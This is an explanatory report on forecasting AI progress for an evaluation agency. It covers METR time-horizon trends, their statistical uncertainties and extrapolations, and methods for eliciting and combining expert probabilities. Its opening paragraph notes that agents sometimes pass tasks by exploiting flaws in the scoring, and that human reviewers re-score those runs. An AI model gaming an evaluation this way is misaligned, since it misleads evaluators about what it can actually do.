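Horizon estimates depend partly on statistical choices. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that human reviewers check suspicious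 runs and re-score them. Suppose a model passes 16 of 31 long tasks, four of them by cheating. Its success rate is 52 per cent if the cheats count as passes, 39 per cent if they count as failures and 44 per cent if the reviewers drop them, so the 50 per cent horizon could be longer or shorter than the length of those tasks depending on the scoring rule.

A few runs can matter this much because long tasks are scarce. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and when a system fails too few tasks, the upper limit on its estimate is poorly constrained. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set.

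METR has since extended its tasks, and in November 2026 it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

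The human task times are also uncertain, but METR treats each one as exactly known, even when it rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend with this uncertainty included, and doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to its stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

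A forecaster can convert an error in the level into a shift in the projected date by multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings the error represents. At one doubling every four months, the correction of March 2026 moves the date by little more than a month, a factor of 2.3 moves it by about five months, and choosing 80 per cent success for Claude Opus 4.6 moves it by about thirteen months. These shifts stay the same size however far ahead the projection runs, while the shift from an error in the slope grows with the length of the projection.

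Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more basic doubt about the slope. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a machine rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to the 40 minutes of o1, a model from December 2024, falls in this easier range. Some of the fast growth since 2023 may thus come from the choice of scale. Extending that rate to tasks of several hundred hours assumes that difficulty there rises as evenly as METR's line implies.

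### From 12 hours to nine billion

The calculation below starts from the 12-hour figure for February 2026, which is still under METR's 16-hour limit. It uses doubling times of seven months, close to the original estimate, and four months, close to the rate since 2023.

| Date | Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 22 | 106 hours | 543 hours | 5 |
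| December 2030 | 58 | 3,700 hours | 278,000 hours | 74 |
| December 2035 | 118 | 1.4 million hours | 9.1 billion hours | 6,400 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the range for the end of 2027 is from under three weeks of one person's work to about three months. For 2030 it is from just under two years to 139 years, and for 2035 from about 700 years to 4.6 million years. Researchers could not time a person on a 700-year task, so by 2035 even the slower path exceeds what they could measure.

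Hours of work by one person may stop being a meaningful measure of difficulty much sooner. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better guide to a task's difficulty. The post notes that the two measures have been very similar in METR's tasks, which stop at around 20 hours, but could diverge quickly beyond that. A projection in solo hours treats two year-long projects as equally hard, even if ten people could finish one in two months but would need eleven for the other because each step depends on the one before.

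The ratio between the two paths doubles about every nine months and passes ten in September 2028. Whether that gap is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose the agency has 40 evaluators and needs 20 new tasks at the limit of what systems can do, and has three people attempt each task to time it (all figures are illustrative). By the end of 2027, this would take between 3 and 16 person-years, so the agency could plan for the lower figure, keep a reserve and adjust. By the end of 2030, it would take between 112 and more than 8,000 person-years. That range is useless for setting a budget, but on either path the agency will need a way to judge difficulty other than timing people. A trend band for task length that ends in 2027 is therefore about right for the agency, and its assumption for 2028 needs a check before the money is spent.

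Recent trend forecasts have erred on the slow side. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from the 12 hours of February 2026, the fast path reaches 167 hours in spring 2027 and the slow path in spring 2028, both before the earliest date in that range. A related forecast, for problems that a model answers at once without writing out its reasoning, became outdated even sooner. Using data up to April 2026, forecasters gave a median prediction that the horizon for such problems could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the horizon of OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to saturating the tasks, but even its lowest plausible value,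 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

### How error grows with distance

Comparing two growth rates shows how a disagreement widens, but not how large the error of a typical forecast will be. Farmer and Lafond took up that question in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using historical costs for 53 technologies. They went back to past dates, projected each cost forward from the data available then, and compared the projections with what followed. Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant average amount each year plus a random shock. In its simplest form, the variance of the forecast error is roughly proportional to

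τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from the shocks, which pile up year after year. The second comes from having estimated the average growth from a short record, since a small mistake in the slope does more damage the further the line runs. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

METR's series covers about seven years, from 2019 to 2026, so m is 7. The typical error is the square root of the variance. It is 1.5 times the one-year error at two years ahead, 2.7 times at five years, and about 4.2 times at nine years, which reaches 2035. These are errors in a logarithm, so if forecasts one year ahead are typically wrong by a factor of two, forecasts nine years ahead are typically wrong by a factor of about 19.

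Farmer and Lafond's formula probably understates the uncertainty in AI forecasts. They studied costs, in many cases over decades, and the formula assumes that the underlying rate of improvement stays constant. The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days suggest that the rate for task horizons may have changed. The formula also doesn't account for future events that change the rate, such as a ban or a new training method, so forecasters have to add these to the baseline separately.

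### Exponential or S-curve

An S-curve rises like an exponential at first, then bends and levels off at a ceiling. Early data on task horizons contain almost no information about where that ceiling is.

If E is the value on the exponential path and L is the ceiling, the matching S-curve has the value E/(1 + E/L). For the four-month path, S-curves with invented ceilings of 1,000 and 100,000 hours lie about 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent below the exponential at the starting point of 12 hours. Neither gap is detectable, because the confidence interval for a single model spans a factor of eleven. The two curves reach 352 and 540 hours by the end of 2027, and about 1,000 and 74,000 hours by the end of 2030.

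METR fits an exponential because it sees no slowdown in its series. It adds that when an S-curve is fitted to the early part alone, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This argument justifies using the exponential for the next year or two, where all the candidate curves nearly agree, but gives no reason to expect the exponential to hold to 2035.

Saturated tests make the problem worse. When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, Astra solved 42 of 43 in a corrected version. A straight line through the two scores would pass 100 per cent within weeks, while a forecaster who saw only the following year's scores, which could barely rise, might think that progress had stopped.

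Tests also saturate at the bottom. Systems that solve none of the problems all score zero, however much they differ, so scores on a hard test stay at zero for a while and then rise suddenly. Forecasters can only use the period when scores are between the bottom and the top, which lasted little more than a year on Tier 4. Task horizons have no fixed maximum in principle, because researchers can keep adding longer tasks, but METR's January set ran out of hard tasks within months.

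### A second series, and the inputs

One remedy is to combine many tests, so that harder ones can still measure progress after easier ones saturate. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this and places models from different years on one scale. According to Epoch, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, links the two series with a rule of thumb that about five index points went with each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon among the models METR measured. On that rule, 17 points in 13 months amount to 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. This agrees well with the fast path but is not independent support for it, because the rule comes from METR's results. If the rule still holds for newer models, it suggests that progress did not slow after METR's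 tasks became too easy. The index is harder for officials to interpret than a task horizon, because a score of 167 means nothing without a comparison, while a horizon of 12 hours can help them picture what a system does.

Both series measure results. Forecasters can also project inputs, mainly computing power, electricity and money, and physical limits give some idea of where their growth must slow. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch asked whether the computing power behind the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It examined the constraints from electricity, chip production, training data, and the delays that arise as more processors exchange results. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. A single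 site of 1 to 5 gigawatts might be possible by then, and developers could go further by spreading a run over several regions. They would also have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Fourfold annual growth in computing power could hardly last until 2035. Five more years of it would multiply computing power by about a thousand, and a site that draws 5 gigawatts would need 5,000. Even with chips ten times as efficient, it would need 500 gigawatts, about as much as the United States now uses on average. The trend in computing power could therefore plausibly end in the early 2030s, a limit that can't be seen from task horizons alone.

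Forecasters still cannot tell from the inputs when ability will level off, because developers also find ways to get more from the same hardware. Recent evidence on Anthropic shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the change to AI helping with research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot determine which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses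 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What a task horizon does not measure

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long an AI system works alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. When METR examined GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of similar length, the model always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the last group. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many copies of a system could solve them in parallel.

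METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person who is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore take an employee who knows the project an hour or two.

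METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and most come from three technical fields. Kwa and colleagues found that systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved on them just as quickly. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This result is relevant to an agency that hopes to automate part of its own work.

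Cost is also missing. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI system achieves an improvement more cheaply than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The six AI models had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300, and two models' apparent gains turned out to be noise.

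Naam believes that these gaps make the horizon charts badly misleading. He relies on figures that Google and OpenAI have published on how AI performs on their own research tasks. He calculates that the task lengths at 80 per cent success are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

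His point about the level is strong because it rests on real work, but his point about speed is weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated share of tasks agents completed unaided rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length they could manage at a low success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as the slow path in the table. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on easy ones. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases at monitoring a training run but in only 35 per cent at launching one, so the averages also hide large differences. The figures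 come from a company that sells the agents, and its researchers may give them different kinds of work from one month to the next.

The agency projects that by December 2027 the best system will have a 50 per cent horizon of between about 100 and 550 hours on well-specified software tasks, if the doubling time stays between four and seven months. To estimate the 80 per cent horizon, it divides both figures by ten, the latest ratio between the two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. It hires for the lower end of the range and reserves money in case the upper end proves right. Doubling times of seven and four months give horizons of 39 and 96 hours for February 2027, so the agency can learn early which is closer, but only if somebody has tasks of that length ready by then. It therefore first buys a set of 40- to 100-hour tasks that no developer has seen.

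## Collecting and combining expert probabilities

The agency's trend lines for AI systems stop at the end of 2027. After that, its workload depends partly on things that test scores don't measure, such as whether parliament makes examinations compulsory and how many companies can still afford to train a frontier model. A careful procedure can turn the opinions of people who follow these matters into probabilities that the agency can compare, combine and later check. The details of the procedure matter because rewording a question can change the answer by decades.

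### Whom to ask

Knowing a subject and judging probabilities well are separate skills. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* cites a study in which more than 80 per cent of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or better, though only about 33 per cent of new businesses survive. The entrepreneurs knew their firms in detail but ignored how such firms usually fare.

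Superforecasters have the opposite strengths. A 2015 study by psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This skill has not fully carried over to AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated that progress more than AI experts had.

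Results also depend on how organisers recruit respondents, and neither of the two surveys described here can represent the whole field. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, but this came from an open online survey, which probably attracted people who already took early dates seriously. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, and more than half said that it would need a fundamental breakthrough.

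Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey's fourth edition. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, about 10 per cent of the recipients answered, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journals from which the sample came. Those researchers know the most about the next models, but they also have a financial interest in what others believe about those models.

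AI systems could now join forecasting panels too. In September 2026 one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on short-range questions. They answer immediately and cost little, but their answers are not independent of one another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about human extinction. He warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls. A panel that counted each model as a separate member would partly be counting those polls again.

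The right mix of experts for the agency depends on the question. A machine-learning researcher has no special insight into how a bill passes through parliament, and a parliamentary lawyer can say little about task horizons. The agency therefore needs both, along with a few people who have a good public forecasting record. It should keep each group's answers separate to see where they differ.

### How the wording moves the answer

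AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for each is the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent.

| Edition | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
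|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 2059, and AI Impacts later used 2060.)

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, yet in the latest edition they are 56 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it also requires economic deployment. The wording does not support this, since respondents were asked when machines "could be built", not when employers will use them. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Respondents may picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

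Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a date or a probability. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years, or around 2043. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30 per cent, and their median reached 50 per cent only at 40 years, or around 2063.

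Some questions are less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four wordings of its question about human extinction produced similar answers. Nobody can tell in advance which questions will be sensitive, so the agency should ask each important question both ways, giving each version to a different half of the panel. If the halves disagree, the agency should include the gap in its stated uncertainty rather than choose the version it prefers.

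Goodwin and Wright describe how people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, because they start from the probability of one event and adjust too little. Suppose a machine needs all of its 100 independent parts to work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working. Many people would expect the machine to have a fair chance of working, but the probability is about 0.003 per cent. A question about whether a system will finish a long project, without help, within a spending limit and before 2030 also combines several conditions. If each of the four has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 41 per cent. Panellists should estimate the probability of each condition as well as the probability that all of them hold.

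### Estimating alone, then together

Panellists should write down their first estimates and reasons before they hear anyone else's. Otherwise the organiser cannot tell whether fifteen people agree independently or fourteen have followed one confident speaker. Delphi feedback and revision then follow, usually over two or three rounds. The organiser should keep the first answers, because they show how much of the final agreement existed before the discussion.

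*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a recent large-scale example. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to lead to a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that severe damage to democracy or privacy also counted. A single large cyberattack might cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anything close to a million deaths. Three rounds of discussion cannot fix a question that combines such different outcomes, so the agency should ask about each one separately.

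Discussion also cannot correct an error that everyone shares. Goodwin and Wright think that exchanging reasons helps, in principle, when there are few past cases to learn from, but they warn that the reasons may all rest on the same false causal theory. They propose adding a devil's advocate to Delphi. On the agency's panel, one member might have to write the strongest case that submissions will fall to three a year by 2029 because training costs force developers to merge.

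People sometimes exchange all their reasons and still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast alone and then worked in teams, and the organisers paid them for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The median AI expert ended with a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 per cent. Months of argument had hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups had access to the same evidence, so they probably differed in how they weighed it. Someone who starts from how rarely species like ours face extinction needs much stronger evidence to reach 3 per cent than someone who starts from the novelty of machines that outthink people.

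No outcome will settle that question in time to be useful. But a persistent disagreement is useful to an agency if it leads to a question that can be answered sooner and on which the two sides expect different results. If half of the panel thinks that automated checks will miss most dangerous behaviour and the other half thinks they will catch it, the agency can use a trial in 2027 to decide which half to believe before it plans for 2030.

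### Conditional questions

A conditional question fixes one uncertainty so that the panel can concentrate on another. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how the economy would grow if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that every group expected almost no extra growth with slow progress, and 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points with moderate progress. Even with rapid progress, only people from the AI industry expected the economy to grow by more than 4 per cent a year. Because the economists were assuming that the technology would arrive, their low forecasts reflected doubts about its effect on the economy rather than about the technology itself.

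Conditional answers can also be checked against each other. If A is the passage of a law that makes examination compulsory, and B is more than twelve submissions in 2029, then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)

Suppose a panellist gives the law a 40 per cent chance, and gives more than twelve submissions a 70 per cent chance with the law and a 25 per cent chance without it. The overall chance of more than twelve submissions must then be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 25 = 43 per cent. If the panellist answered 60 per cent when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and the organiser can ask which one they would change.

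The difference between 70 and 25 per cent may not measure the law's effect. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people usually ask a conditional question when they want to know about a cause. A serious accident in 2027 might push parliament to pass the law and also push developers to seek examinations voluntarily. Submissions would then be high in the years after the law passed, even though the law had added little. The ordinary conditional question is enough for the agency, which only needs to know how busy it will be if the law passes, whatever the reason. A minister deciding whether to propose the law needs the causal effect. Asking the panel to imagine a vote so close that one member's illness decides it could bring the estimate closer to that effect, because the illness would not influence developers.

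Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expect gradual improvement, but for now an AI system's success on ordinary questions is a poor reason to trust its conditional forecasts.

### Combining the answers

Three panellists give an event probabilities of 10, 30 and 80 per cent. The median, the middle value, is 30 per cent. The mean is 40 per cent. A third method works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

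1. Convert the probabilities to odds: 10/90 = 0.111, 30/70 = 0.429 and 80/20 = 4.
2. Multiply the odds and take the cube root, because there are three of them: (0.111 × 0.429 × 4)^(1/3) = 0.575.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.575 / (1 + 0.575) = 36.5 per cent.

This is the geometric mean of the odds. The three methods react very differently when one panellist becomes more extreme.

| Estimates (per cent) | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
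|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 80 | 30 | 40 | 36.5 |
| 1, 30, 80 | 30 | 37 | 20.6 |
| 10, 30, 99 | 30 | 46.3 | 62.6 |

The median suits a panel whose extreme answers may be slips, misreadings or attempts to influence the result, because one person cannot move it far. But it also leaves out the view of a well-informed minority. The mean is right if the agency believes that one of the three panellists has the correct probability but it has no idea which one. The mean also keeps a warning from a few people visible, so it is a sensible choice when ignoring them would do great harm.

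The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers more weight than the arithmetic mean of probabilities does. When a forecast drops from 10 to 1 per cent, the probability falls by only 9 points, but the odds fall by a factor of 11. If a forecaster has good reason to say 1 per cent, the arithmetic mean nearly discards that information. The geometric mean therefore suits experienced forecasters who have learned to use small probabilities with care. It fails when anyone answers 0 or 100 per cent, because a single zero makes the pooled probability zero. Adamczewski could not apply it to the AI Impacts data for this reason. Replacing the extreme answers with milder ones would have required choosing a limit, and that choice would have largely determined the result.

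Reporting the mean instead of the median can change a survey's headline figure. In the 2024 edition of AI Impacts' survey, the median answer to the general question about extinction or similarly severe loss of power was 10 per cent. The mean was 18.3 per cent because some respondents gave very high probabilities.

Organisers of forecasting tournaments sometimes push the pooled figure towards 0 or 100 per cent. If three people reach 70 per cent from independent evidence, their combined evidence justifies more than 70 per cent. The Good Judgment Project used this adjustment successfully, but the case for using it with AI panels is weak, because their members mostly read the same test results and company announcements.

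A single pooled figure does not show how far the experts disagree. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents put the probability of full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 near zero and another put it near certainty, so an average would describe hardly anyone's view. He recommends publishing the range that contains the central half of the answers. In his combined results for tasks and occupations, the median probability of full automation by 2048 is 20 per cent, but a quarter of the experts put it below 1 per cent and another quarter above 60 per cent.

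### What the current dates are conditional on

The best-known dates for human-level AI run from 2028 to 2098, but they refer to different events and rest on different assumptions.

| Source | What has to happen | 50 per cent date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
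| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could be built for any occupation | 2098 | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests of "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 | None stated |

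The Forecasting Research Institute's figure comes from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the expert's median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

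The year 2050 is therefore not the date by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying by 80 per cent gives a rough chance of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 per cent in the late 2050s. (The calculation is approximate, because it treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

The gap between the panel's date and AI Impacts' earlier date of 2042 must come at least partly from the people asked and the form of the question. A stricter definition does not explain it, because AI Impacts includes physical tasks and requires machines to beat people at all of them, which sounds harder. The panel had also seen sixteen more months of progress. Asking when a majority will agree that AGI exists adds the time it takes to persuade them. Questions that ask people to predict what other panellists will say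 can also confuse readers, because a forecast that 25 per cent of a panel will call progress rapid is different from a 25 per cent chance that progress will be rapid. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised an earlier report after an error over a question of this kind.

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part and gives recent ones more weight. The weaker question requires a single system to pass four tests: a conversation test, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one includes assembling a model car from its parts. A system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to run an office. By July 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the weaker question and about 1,900 the harder one.

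Most of these dates have moved earlier, but not steadily. AI Impacts' date for HLMI fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should revise in both directions, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that they reacted too slowly. But there were only three revisions, and AI Impacts surveyed a new sample of people each time. FutureSearch found that the Metaculus community moved its date later between 2025 and 2026, but that every forecaster it tracked who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Other groups work from models of AI research instead of opinion. In one such forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

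An older survey also makes the movement in forecasts look less dramatic. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median 50 per cent date between 2040 and 2050. It used a less demanding definition of machine intelligence, but comparing the dates alone would suggest that a decade of rapid progress had changed forecasts very little.

Surveying the same people again avoids one of these problems, because a change in the sample cannot then explain a change in the average. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants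 gave a second answer within one point of their first.

The institute's panel also forecast when an AI system would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, a question much closer to the agency's work. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. The best 80 per cent horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, which is 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. At one doubling every four to seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours during 2027. In the last days of the survey, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which would bring that date forward. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their median allows for a severe one. An agency that used 2030 without comparing it with the trend could start preparing its longer tests three years late.

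### What is known about accuracy at long range

Forecasting tournaments mostly use questions that resolve within a year or so, while the agency is asking about events two to four years away. Luke Muehlhauser's review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), examined past forecasts of ten years or more. He found it hard to tell from them whether long-range forecasters are good or bad, because many forecasts were too vague to judge, few gave probabilities, and there was usually no simpler method to compare against to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

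*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test of probabilities over such periods. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances of changes in national borders and of countries acquiring nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the researchers later scored these estimates against what had happened. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. This is a better result than Tetlock's earlier finding that experts did little better than chance at five years, but the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely. The number of countries with nuclear weapons may change by one in a decade, whereas the record for AI task horizons has changed several times in a single year.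 The finding therefore probably applies better to slow parts of the AI outlook, such as the number of trained evaluators or the passage of a treaty, than to capabilities.

Technology forecasts are a closer comparison. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared the predicted dates of events in published forecasts, drawn from government documents and other sources, with the actual dates. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert judgement was best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Events were as likely to come late as early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the reason was unclear from the data. These findings support the agency taking dates from trends where a usable series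 exists and asking experts whether something will happen. The forecasts were made decades before today's AI systems, so the advantage for computing may not extend to them.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), in which Kott and Perconti graded forecasts published in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 by how far each had come true. They judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects such as new weapons. This gives some encouragement for forecasting AI, which also processes information, but armies plan equipment decades ahead and then pay for it, so forecasters who knew the plans had an advantage. The forecasts also described what armed forces would have by a certain year, so their accuracy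 does not show that the writers could have given good probabilities or predicted whether a technology would arrive in 2012 or 2019.

The agency needs to know whether AI events that a panel gives a 30 per cent chance, three years ahead, happen about 30 per cent of the time. None of these studies tests this. The agency should therefore treat such figures as rough, and prefer decisions that would still be right if the true probability were 15 or 50 per cent.

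### The agency's panel

The agency recruits fifteen people. Five test AI systems outside the companies that build them, four work for developers or chip suppliers, three know how legislation moves through parliament, and three have strong public forecasting records. The agency also buys answers from one AI forecasting service and shows them to the panel in the second round, but leaves them out of the pooled forecast. The questions cover 2028 to 2030. The thresholds and the panel are illustrative.

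| Condition | Question | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 per cent task horizon is at least 300 hours at the end of 2027 | Will one system complete at least half of 40 secret two-week software projects at the agency's first attempt to test it, by the end of 2029? | The agency's test results |
| The horizon is below 300 hours | The same | The same |
| Parliament makes examination compulsory by the end of 2027 | Will developers submit more than twelve systems in 2029? | The agency's register |
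| Examination stays voluntary | The same | The same |
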